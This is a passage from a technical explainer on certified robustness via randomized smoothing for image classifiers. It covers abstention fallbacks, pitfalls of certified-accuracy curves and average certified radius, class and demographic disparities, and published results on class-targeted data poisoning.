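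The second model can also leave the whole system without the certificate's guarantee. Suppose a supplier returns the label of the bare network f whenever PREDICT abstains. An attacker could then look for a change of length 1.0 to the cat photograph that makes PREDICT abstain and f return "dog". If one exists, the system would return a wrong label inside the certified ball, even though the guarantees for g and PREDICT still held. The fallback must be at least as robust as the whole system is claimed to be.

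A better second stage is a larger vote by the same classifier. A system could start with 100 votes, take 1,000 fresh ones if PREDICT abstains, and take 10,000 more if it abstains again. At the 2019 abstention rates, the system would use at most about 620 votes per image on average. An attacker could force it to use all 11,100 votes on an image, so the supplier needs spare computing capacity or a limit on requests. Each stage has its own chance of error, so with alpha at 0.001 per stage, the chance of error across the whole sequence is at most 0.003.

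**Refusal** requires almost no resources and can handle any number of inputs. Its danger depends on what the system does with a refused input. If a door stays locked when the system cannot identify a face, an attacker can shut out a particular person. If a malware scanner lets a file through when it has no verdict, an attacker who forces it to abstain gets the same result as one who forces the label "harmless".

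**A safe stop** suits machines that can halt without causing harm, but it lets an attacker control where they halt. A sticker on one road sign could stop every approaching car and block the road. Stopping is also unsafe in some places, such as a motorway lane or a level crossing.

### Reducing and containing forced abstention

Taking more votes is the simplest defence, and the first thousand or so provide most of the gain. Raising alpha helps much less. With 100 votes, raising PREDICT's alpha from 0.001 to 0.01 extends the answer-assured radius for the cat photograph only from 0.72 to about 0.77, and allows ten times as many wrong answers.

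The answer-assured radius is a certificate with a margin, of the kind Cohen and colleagues suggested. A supplier can print it beside the ordinary certificate: "g returns 'cat' within 1.145, and our program, which uses 100 votes, returns 'cat' at least 99.9% of the time within 0.72." Lorenz and colleagues called for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. This statement provides one for small changes at prediction time, subject to CERTIFY's own failure probability, but it does not cover planted triggers that lie outside the ball.

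Rate limits protect a shared fallback from one customer who submits thousands of altered images. A separate review queue for each customer keeps one customer's backlog from delaying the rest. Neither helps when the attacker alters a physical object, such as a road sign, because the images then come from honest users' cameras.

Monitoring the abstention rate can reveal a large attack. With 10,000 independent images a day and a normal rate of 1%, the daily number of abstentions would usually be between 80 and 120, and an alarm set to go off above 130 would do so by chance less than once a year. Fog or a new camera could also set it off, so someone has to look at the images. An attacker who wants to block one person needs only a few abstentions, too few to notice in the total. Counting abstentions by camera, location and customer makes such attacks easier to spot.

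Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. This is the right standard if an attacker may have planted a trigger, because the attacker can add that trigger to any image. For small changes at prediction time, a supplier can estimate the load from the certified radii. With 100 votes at sigma 0.5, an attack of length 0.33 cannot reliably force abstention on an image whose certified radius is at least 0.75. The ResNet-50 tested by Zargarbashi and colleagues reached that radius on 45.5% of photographs, so the fallback would need to be ready for the other 54.5%.

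## Read certified accuracy curves and average radii with care

Some of the 45.5% of photographs that reached radius 0.75 were certified with the wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes them, which lowers the figure to about 41%. To draw a certified accuracy curve, a developer runs CERTIFY on every test image and plots the certified accuracy at each radius r. At r = 0 the curve shows the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, counting abstentions as errors, and it never rises as r increases.

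The curve does not show why it leaves an image out. At radius 0.75, the missing 59% may have a wrong label, no label, or the right label with a shorter radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies networks that predict an angle, therefore reports two figures. Absolute certified accuracy, the usual figure, is the share of all inputs that are answered correctly and certified to at least a given radius. Conditional certified accuracy is the share of correct answers among only the inputs certified to at least that radius. For the same ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, the absolute figure is about 48% and the conditional figure 87%. A supplier can sometimes raise the conditional figure just by certifying fewer images, so a buyer needs both.

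### The best value at each radius

Papers often report the best certified accuracy at each radius, and these values usually come from different classifiers. The table shows this for the ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019, with accuracies in percent.

| Classifier | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
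| Sigma 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigma 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Best at each radius | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |

No single classifier achieves all the results in the last row. The one with 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 has 44% accuracy on unaltered photographs, not the 67% shown in that row. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues found that the sigma giving the largest radius varies widely between images, so any single value gives many images a smaller radius than they could have. Their system, which picks a sigma for each image, needs about 60% more computation.

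A supplier can avoid the problem by choosing one sigma and reporting the whole curve for it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* does this for each method, choosing the sigma whose curve has the largest area under it.

### The drop to zero

Each curve falls to zero past the largest radius that CERTIFY can return, which is 0.95 at sigma 0.25 with 100,000 copies. The images that drop out there have the most lopsided votes, and g may be stable on them much further out, so the zeros in the table do not show that the classifiers become fragile.

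The radius at which the curve drops depends on the sample count. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' classifier at sigma 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 25% at radius 0.75. With 1,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, the largest certifiable radius would be 0.62, so the same network's certified accuracy at 0.75 would be zero. Two curves are comparable only if they use the same sample count and alpha.

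### Sampling error in the test set

Certification is slow, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet photographs. Their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. This error comes from the choice of photographs and is separate from the gap between approximate and exact certified accuracy, which comes from CERTIFY's noise. On CIFAR-10 they used all 10,000 test images, so the margin is about 1 point.

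Comparisons are more precise when both classifiers are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they differ affect the gap between them. Suppose that, of the 500 photographs, A certifies 20 that B misses and B certifies 10 that A misses. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. If each of those 30 photographs were equally likely to favor either classifier, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

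### Average certified radius

Average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over a test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. (*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses ACR to mean absolute certified accuracy.) The average radius equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, because an image with radius 1.2 raises the curve at every radius up to 1.2. A low, wide curve can therefore have the same ACR as a high, narrow one.

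Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. Their first objection is that a classifier that ignores its input can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies. The proof is short:

1. In a test set with K classes, the most common class has at least 1/K of the images.
2. Let f return that class for every input. It is right on those images, and all N noisy copies always agree.
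3. CERTIFY then gives each of those images a radius of σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), so the ACR is at least (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit.

To exceed an ACR of M, it is enough that N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

The theorem is correct, but the number of copies it requires is often impractically large. On CIFAR-10 at sigma 0.5, a constant classifier would need more than 10^29 copies per image to match the ACR of 0.56 that an ordinary noise-trained network achieves. With 100,000 copies, it scores 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet. A constant classifier can get a misleadingly high ACR in practice when there are few classes or one class dominates. If 90% of the files in a malware test set are harmless, a scanner that calls every file harmless gets an ACR of 1.71 at sigma 0.5, more than twice the best CIFAR-10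 score at that sigma in the 2025 paper.

### An order that reverses twice

Sun and colleagues also show that which classifier has the higher ACR can depend on the number of samples. Their example uses sigma = 1, alpha = 0.001 and a test set with two equally common classes. It compares a classifier that always returns the first class with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

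| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies, the lower with 100, and the higher again with 200 or more. Its ACR has no upper limit, while the other classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. With the standard 100,000 copies, the scores are about 1.91 and 1.26, so the constant classifier scores much higher even though it is wrong on half of the images.

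The certified accuracy curves show the difference. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has 50% certified accuracy out to radius 1.83, and the other has 100% out to 0.91. The areas under the curves are almost equal, but a buyer who needs a radius of 0.5 gets twice the certified accuracy from the second classifier.

### Why easy images dominate

The same bias affects real classifiers, because the radius grows faster as the vote approaches unanimity. The slope of σ Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.5σ just above p = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 2,500σ at 0.9999. Below 0.5, CERTIFY returns no radius, so the slope of the certified radius is zero.

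Suppose better training raises p_A for the cat photograph from 0.99 to 0.999. With 100,000 noisy copies at sigma 0.5, its radius grows from 1.145 to about 1.50. A different improvement might raise the share of noisy copies labeled correctly from 0 to 0.76 for another photograph, giving it a correct label and a radius of about 0.35. Both changes add about the same amount to ACR, although the first helps a photograph that was already safe and the second corrects a mistake. Raising the second photograph's share from 0 to only 0.49 would add nothing to ACR.

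In this argument, Sun and colleagues use p_A for the probability of the true label, not the winning label. The two probabilities are equal when g is right, but when g is wrong, the true label's can be close to 0 while the winning label's is close to 1. They call an image easy if p_A is more than one half and hard if it is less.

### How the score influenced training

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used CERTIFY. Ten of the papers customized the network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported average certified radius (ACR), and seven based their claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

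Sun and colleagues measured gradients to see which images the newer training methods favor. An image's gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment it contributes to the network's parameters, so images with longer gradients influence training more. The table gives average gradient lengths at sigma 0.5. Gaussian training is the 2019 method of training on noisy images, and SmoothAdv adds Salman and colleagues' adversarial examples to Cohen and colleagues' method. The other methods date from 2020 to 2023.

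| Training method | Hard images | Easy images | Ratio of easy to hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.7 | 10.1 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 19.3 | 15.0 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.8 | 11.7 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 7.1 | 30.5 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

All four newer methods give easy images more relative weight than Gaussian training does, and CAT-RS, which has the highest ACR, gives them by far the most. ACR does not always rise with this weight, since Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio. Gradient length is only a rough measure of influence.

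### A record ACR from neglecting hard images

If ACR rewards work on easy images, then deliberately neglecting the hard ones should raise it. Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making three changes to Gaussian training:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, they permanently dropped every training image whose true label got less than 40% or 50% of the votes, depending on sigma. This removed 9% of the images at sigma 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.0.
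2. Every ten passes, they estimated the radius of each remaining image from 16 noisy copies and showed the network images with large radii more often, up to about 1.6 times as often as the rest.
3. When the network labelled a noisy copy correctly, they altered the noise in small steps, keeping its length the same, until the network made a mistake or a step limit was reached. This gave it something to learn from images it almost always got right.

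The resulting ACRs were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The lead at sigma 0.25 is within the variation between training runs (three repeats averaged 0.561, with a standard deviation of 0.002), but the lead at sigma 1.0 is far larger. On ImageNet, a version without the second change fell slightly short of the best ACRs but recovered 85% to 97% of their gain over Gaussian training.

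The next table shows the losses that came with the record at sigma 0.5 and includes a network trained with only the first two changes. Certified accuracies are in percent.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| First two changes | 0.672 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
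| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The network with the record ACR is the least accurate on unaltered images, scoring more than 9 points below Gaussian training. The network in the second row is the better choice for a buyer who needs a radius of 0.25, although its ACR is much lower.

The second row also complicates the paper's argument. Dropping a fifth of the training images and favoring the easy ones barely reduced accuracy and raised certified accuracy at every radius above zero. Most of the accuracy loss came with the third change. At sigma 1.0, however, the first change removed far more images and by itself reduced accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

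Sun and colleagues' statement that all the leading methods sacrifice hard inputs is also too broad. In their ImageNet results at sigma 1.0, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training's 43.6% accuracy on unaltered images and has a higher certified accuracy at every other radius listed. A rise in ACR can therefore reflect either a real improvement or gains on easy images combined with losses on hard ones, and readers need the curve to tell which.

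### The case for keeping ACR

ACR divided by the largest radius CERTIFY can return is the average certified accuracy against attacks with lengths drawn uniformly from zero to that radius. For CAT-RS at sigma 0.5, this is 0.757 / 1.91, or about 40%. Someone with no idea how large the attacks will be might reasonably want this average, but most buyers have some idea, and an attacker does not choose lengths at random.

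Researchers have continued to use ACR. Later in 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed new best results in both certified accuracy and ACR. Reporting the two together is much safer than reporting ACR alone, because a constant classifier's low accuracy would show up at radius zero. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, since certified accuracy at large radii has risen.

When sample count and alpha are fixed, they recommend reporting, for each radius, the highest certified accuracy achieved at any sigma. This suits a comparison of training methods, because a developer can choose a radius first and then train the best network for it, but it doesn't suit a buyer, who gets only one network.

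### Report the distribution of p_A

For cases where the sample count varies, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A itself. For every value p from 0.5 to 1, the supplier gives the share of test images whose true label gets at least that share of the votes, estimated from 100,000 noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how this relates to ACR, which it writes as an integral:

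ACR = ∫ R(p) · density(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to 1.

Here R(p) is the radius for vote share p at the chosen sample count and alpha, and the density describes how common each vote share is in the test set. To match the usual ACR, the vote share must be the true label's. The density depends on the network and the data and does not seem to follow any standard formula, so nobody can reconstruct it from the average.

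A buyer can use the distribution to predict certified accuracy under settings that need less computation, without running the network again. Sun and colleagues consider a small device that can process only 100 copies, with alpha at 0.01, sigma at 1.0 and a required radius of 0.5. An image then needs a p_A of about 0.81. In their network, 31.6% of images reach that level, so the expected certified accuracy is about 31.6%, compared with 36.5% under the standard settings.

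This method counts only images above 0.81 as certified, and it counts all of them, but an image at exactly 0.81 gets the required votes only about half the time. A more exact forecast would calculate each image's chance of getting enough votes and average those chances.

For a single sigma, the distribution contains the same information as a certified accuracy curve. Radius r corresponds to a vote share p_A of about Φ(r/σ), so a certified accuracy of 49.6% at radius 0.5 and sigma 0.5 means that about 49.6% of images have a p_A of at least 0.84. Sun and colleagues use this relation to convert older published curves. Unlike the curve, the distribution doesn't depend on alpha, and it depends little on the sample count when that count is large. However, distributions for different sigmas are not directly comparable, because a p_A of 0.84 corresponds to a radius of 0.25 at sigma 0.25 and 1.0 at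 sigma 1.0.

Comparing distributions often doesn't show which network is better. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, one network is better than another only if it has the larger share of images at every p from 0.5 upward. CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by this rule at sigma 0.5, but at every sigma, Gaussian training is best for p up to about 0.65 and falls behind above that. A buyer who needs a particular radius can choose by comparing the networks at that radius.

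The distribution must also be of the true label's share of the votes. A constant classifier gives its winning label 100% of the votes on every image, so plotting the winner's share would make the classifier look perfect.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler figure, boundary mass, which is the share of test images whose lower bound on p_A is between 0.5 and 0.75. On CIFAR-10 at sigma 0.25, a network trained to predict votes, based on the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, had a certified accuracy of 72.8% at radius zero, compared with 70.9% for real sampling. But its boundary mass was 67.6%, compared with 17.0% for real sampling. The network therefore gave about two thirds of the images a radius below 0.17, which cannot be seen from its certified accuracy at radius zero.

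### What a complete results table contains

Some settings change the results so much that a table is hard to interpret without them. Park and colleagues' main comparison uses 10,000 copies and an alpha of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual value. This raises the largest possible radius to 3.64 sigma, from 3.20 with the usual alpha, and allows each sampled certificate up to a one in four chance of being false.

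The certified radius also depends on the formula used. If the winning label gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the longer formula gives a radius of 0.58 sigma, while the two-class form gives none. But the longer formula needs bounds that hold for several classes at once, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The simplest safe method divides alpha by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. To divide alpha by a smaller number, they use a first sample to group unlikely classes together, then divide by the number of groups. They also give a counterexample showing that dividing alpha by only two can fail.

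A buyer should therefore ask for a table with these contents:

- One row for each classifier on offer, with its sigma and training method, and certified accuracy from radius zero up to the largest radius CERTIFY can return.
- The number of test images, how the supplier chose them, and the margin of error. If the supplier claims to have a better training method, the table should include results from several training runs.
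- The sample count, alpha, the radius formula and the type of confidence bound.
- At the radius the buyer needs, separate shares for correct certificates, wrong certificates, labels with too short a radius, and abstentions.
- The distribution of the true label's vote share. If the supplier reports ACR, the score of a constant classifier on the same test set should stand beside it.

Better still, the supplier can provide a file that lists, for every test image, the true label, the candidate label and the vote counts, including the count for the true label. The buyer can then recalculate the accuracy figures for any radius or alpha and sort the results by class.

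## Break the results down by class and group

Sorting the results by class can reveal differences that are not visible in the overall figures. A classifier with 60% certified accuracy might certify 85% of cars and only 30% of cats, and a buyer whose system must recognise cats needs to know the 30% figure. Smoothing itself causes part of these differences, because the vote changes the size of the region in which each label wins.

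### How the vote shrinks a region

As the earlier one-dimensional example showed, a label that f returns only on a short interval can disappear from g. If f returns "cat" only between −a and a, the "cat" share of the vote at the middle is

2Φ(a/σ) − 1.

This share drops below one half once sigma exceeds about 1.48a, and the smoothed classifier then stops predicting the class. The next table gives the exact vote shares when a is 1.

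| Sigma | Half-width of g's "cat" interval | "Cat" votes at the middle | Certified radius at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 95.4% | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 59.5% | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 0.48 | 52.5% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | none | 49.5% | none |

Suppliers usually raise sigma to get larger radii, but for this class that makes the radius smaller unless sigma is below about 0.25. Below that value, raising sigma helps because the number of noisy copies limits the radius.

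Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, extend the analysis to many dimensions. If f's "cat" region is a ball of radius a, the "cat" share at its centre is the probability that the noise is shorter than a. In d dimensions the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d, so the class disappears once sigma exceeds about a/√d. Their calculations put the limit at 0.651a in three dimensions and 0.141a in 50. (The limit they prove for two classes is looser, at √2 times a/√d.)

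In a space with as many dimensions as an ImageNet photograph has values, the share of noisy copies inside a ball rises abruptly with the ball's radius. At sigma 0.5, a ball of radius 193 contains about 0.3% of the noisy copies of its centre, while a ball of radius 195 contains 99.8%.

A region can also shrink without being enclosed. At the tip of a cone, less than half of the noise falls inside, so g's boundary moves back from the tip. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the distance it moves is proportional to sigma. If θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its side, the distance is about σ√d / tan θ. For an ImageNet-sized image at sigma 0.5, the boundary moves back about 0.34 even when θ is 89.9 degrees and the cone is almost flat.

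They also conclude that a class cannot get certificates at a sigma of 0.708 or more, however large the images are, if its region lies inside the ball of radius √d/2 around mid-grey, which contains all valid images. (With the sharper limit of a/√d, the figure is about 0.5.) The conclusion does not apply to regions that extend well beyond this ball. A network trained on noisy images can have such regions, because noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1 and the network learns to label the resulting images.

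### Class accuracies on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, smoothed each at the same sigma, and recorded the accuracy of the best and worst of the ten classes. In the next table, overall accuracy is the ACR divided by the mean radius of the correctly labelled images.

| Sigma | Worst class | Best class | Overall accuracy | Mean radius, correct images | ACR |
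|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 82% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 64% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 47% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 27% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 18% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

A supplier who reports only the mean radius of correctly labelled images can make every increase in sigma look like an improvement. As sigma rose from 0.12 to 1.0, the mean radius tripled, but accuracy on the worst class fell by more than two thirds. Results varied by at most about 5 points between training runs, far less than the gap between classes.

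Training on more noisy copies of each image helped only up to a point. With 25 copies instead of one, the worst class's result at sigma 0.5 rose from 46% to 52%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero.

In a separate test, they smoothed networks that had not been trained with noise. On CIFAR-10 without smoothing, class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%. At sigma 0.25, more than three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy, and at sigma 0.5 one class had 98% while most of the others had 0%. On ImageNet at sigma 0.5, at least three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy and the best reached 56%. These collapses occur mainly because f was not trained on noisy images, so they are a poor guide to a system that was.

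An audit should sort results by the label g returns as well as by true class. If g calls nearly every CIFAR-10 image a frog, its accuracy on frogs is close to 100%, but a "frog" label is right only about one time in ten. Customers see the label and not the true class, so they need to know how often the label is right.

### When noisy training favours one class

Training with noise can move the boundaries too. In a simplified version of an example by Mohapatra and colleagues, half of the training examples belong to class 1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class 2, with nine tenths at −1 and the rest very far to the right. Without noise, a classifier can label every example correctly.

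With noise above about sigma 2.18, the clusters at 0 and −1 blur together. Of all examples, 50% are class 1 examples in that area and 45% are class 2 examples there, so the classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data labels both clusters class 1. It gets every class 1 example right but only a tenth of class 2. The vote does not correct this, because the boundary between the clusters is a single point with one label on each side.

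Noisy training therefore tends to expand compact classes, while the vote tends to shrink them. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the two effects do not cancel, and that at high sigma the expansion can let some compact classes dominate the others. A buyer cannot predict from a class's shape whether the class will expand or shrink, and has to measure the net effect.

### How much of the gap comes from smoothing

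Some classes are harder than others for any classifier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that certified error was high on cats and dogs and low on cars and ships. Cats and dogs also had the highest error rates in their ordinary network, at 11.3% and 10.0%, compared with 1.8% for cars.

They mainly studied adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images and involves no vote. It raised the error on unaltered cats to 34.8% and on cars to 6.1%. The gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but both error rates roughly tripled, so cats still had about six times the error rate of cars. Whether a defence makes classes less equal can therefore depend on whether one looks at the difference between error rates or their ratio, so a supplier should report the rates themselves.

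Mohapatra and colleagues' unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 18 points between its best and worst classes, and their noise-trained smoothed network at sigma 1.0 had a gap of 52. About a third of the smoothed network's gap therefore existed without smoothing, though this estimate is crude because the two networks were trained differently.

The other two thirds have more than one cause. Noise hides the fine detail that separates a cat from a dog, which makes those images harder for any classifier. The vote then magnifies the difference. Suppose f is right on 60% of the noisy copies of every car and 40% of the noisy copies of every cat, and calls the other 60% of the cat copies "dog". On individual copies, f's accuracy differs by 20 points between the two classes, but g labels every car correctly and every cat wrongly.

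A supplier can separate these causes by reporting three accuracies for each class:

- an ordinary network of the same design, trained and tested without noise
- f on single noisy copies
- g

The noise and training on it cause the drop from the first to the second, and the vote causes the change from the second to the third.

### Differences between groups of people

The same breakdown applies to groups that are not classes, such as people of different races in a system that estimates age. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, applied it to two collections of face photographs. They used 18,966 training and 4,742 test images in five age groups from UTKFace, and 14,007 training and 3,445 test images in eight age groups from Adience. They note that guessing age from a face is ethically questionable and use the task only to show that the problem exists.

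The measure compares a group's ACR with that of everyone else. On UTKFace, people labelled black and people aged 40 to 60 tended to have smaller smoothing radii with every network tested. People labelled Asian and children under 15 had larger radii. For ages 15 to 25 and over 60, whether the radii were smaller or larger depended on the network. On Adience, the radii differed little between men and women.

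Part of a racial gap can come from the mix of ages in each group. Suppose children have a mean radius of 0.6 and people aged 40 to 60 have 0.2, whatever their race. If a group contains only these two ages, it would average 0.40 if half were children and 0.28 if 20% were. The second average is 30% lower, even though race makes no difference among people of the same age. An audit should therefore compare groups within each class as well as overall. A gap due to the mix of ages still leaves one group with less protection, but the remedy is to improve the classifier for the age range with the smaller radius.

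Five of the six UTKFace networks were pretrained on ImageNet. After one pass through the face data, these five already showed differences between groups, while the network trained from scratch mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues conclude that pretraining introduced biases. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network trained from scratch was still close to guessing after one pass.

They also measured robustness by attacking the unsmoothed networks. On UTKFace, the attacks and the smoothing radii agreed about three quarters of the time on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. On CIFAR-100 they agreed only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Auditing the unsmoothed network f for fairness therefore doesn't replace auditing the smoothed classifier g.

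### Altered training data aimed at one class

An attacker can deliberately create a disparity between classes. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, altered training images of a single class so that the trained network had small certified radii on that class. The labels stayed correct, and no pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image changed by more than 0.03, or about 8 of 256 levels. Unlike the planted triggers described earlier, this attack needs no mark on the images later given to the network.

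The attack repeats two steps. It first trains a network on the current data with the method the victim is expected to use. It then adjusts the altered images slightly, in the direction that most reduces the retrained network's mean radius on the chosen class.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. The attacker shifts all the training examples of one class away from the other class, and the learned boundary moves half as far in the same direction. The boundary is now closer to the real examples of the shifted class, which have not moved. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.03 in every value has an L2 length of 1.66, which is large compared with a typical radius.

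The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results when the chosen class was "ship". MACER is a training method that directly maximises the certified radius.

| Training method | Sigma | Mean radius, clean data | Mean radius, altered data | Reduction | Accuracy on ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% | 85.8% to 26.8% |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.221 | 65% | 75.0% to 42.3% |
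| MACER | 0.25 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 36% | 83.8% to 72.4% |
| MACER | 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.521 | 31% | 72.9% to 65.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% | 78.8% to 55.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.277 | 42% | 65.8% to 49.1% |

The paper's abstract says the attack can cut the radius by more than 30%. That is true of every CIFAR-10 result in the table, but in four of the nine tests on MNIST digits the reduction was only 25% to 27%.

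The ships also became easier to attack. For the Gaussian network at sigma 0.25, the average change needed to alter g's label on a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

Training with noise had protected against older poisoning attacks. Data designed to ruin an ordinary CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy on the target class from 93% to below 1%, but the network trained with Gaussian noise still reached 88%. The new attack succeeds because the attacker accounts for the noise when designing the poisoned data. It also worked against training methods other than the one the attacker had assumed. Mehra and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet, where it would have required too much computation.

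Damage to one class barely changes the overall figures. In the worst case in the table, the radius for ships falls by 0.462. If the other nine classes stay the same, the ACR for the whole test set falls by 0.046, and with 1,000 classes it would fall by less than 0.0005. A buyer who suspects the training data should compare each class with the same class in a network trained on data from a trusted source.

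### Training for the worst class

Several methods try to improve certified robustness on the worst class without reducing it on the others. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent one, which uses g's confusion matrix with the diagonal set to zero. Each column is a true class, each row is a returned label, and each off-diagonal entry is the share of the true class that gets that wrong label. Each column therefore sums to the error rate of its class.

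They prove a bound on the worst class's error rate on new data that grows with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number that summarises its overall size. The training method tries to reduce this number:

1. Before each pass through the data, estimate g's confusion matrix on the training images, using 100 noisy copies.
2. Calculate how much each entry contributes to the largest eigenvalue.
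3. During the pass, give each image an extra penalty for being mislabelled, weighted by the contribution of its entry.

The method actually calculates the largest singular value, which can differ from the largest eigenvalue when the matrix is not symmetric. Suppose a ten-class classifier mislabels 60% of cats, spread evenly over the other nine labels, and makes no other mistakes. The largest eigenvalue is 0 and the largest singular value is 0.2. The singular value is also 0.2 if every class has a 20% error rate, spread evenly in the same way. So you cannot tell from the singular value alone whether the errors are concentrated in one class, but you can tell from the weights in step 2, which put the whole penalty on cats in the first case.

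The tests started with networks already trained by the methods of Cohen and colleagues or Salman and colleagues. These networks were trained for ten more passes, and the table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after.

| Starting network | Sigma | Radius | Worst class | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.25 | 32% to 42% | 60.0% to 60.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% to 20% | 41.4% to 41.2% |
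| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2% to 4% | 23.4% to 23.6% |
| Salman and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22% to 28% | 50.0% to 50.0% |
| Salman and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.12 | 26% to 38% | 59.6% to 59.8% |

The new training hardly lowered overall accuracy. Four earlier methods, including one by Xu and colleagues that gives more weight to classes with high error, also tended to help the worst class, but some lowered overall certified accuracy by up to 2 points. Even after the new training, certified accuracy for the worst class at sigma 0.5 and radius 0.5 was less than half the overall certified accuracy.

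The size of the gains is uncertain because the test used only 50 images per class. Each image counts for 2 percentage points, so the rise from 32% to 42% amounts to five images. The worst class improved at every radius where the starting network of Cohen and colleagues had any certified accuracy. This makes a real gain more plausible, but the results at different radii are not independent because they use the same images.

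On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 12% to 18% for the class that was initially worst. Jin and colleagues tested only that class individually, so another class may have become the worst.

Other training choices can lower the results for the worst class. Methods that raise ACR by favouring easy images carry an obvious risk of this, and a supplier who drops hard images from the training set should say which classes those images came from.

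### How many examples an audit needs

Small samples make classes look more unequal than they are. If all ten classes had a true certified accuracy of 60% and the audit used 50 images of each, the worst class would score about 49% on average and the best about 71%. With 1,000 images of each, those averages would be about 58% and 62%.

The next table gives the number of images needed per class for a given margin of error. It assumes a certified accuracy near 50%, which requires the most images. The last two columns give the numbers needed for the margins of all classes to hold at once with 95% confidence, which matters to a buyer who will look for the worst class.

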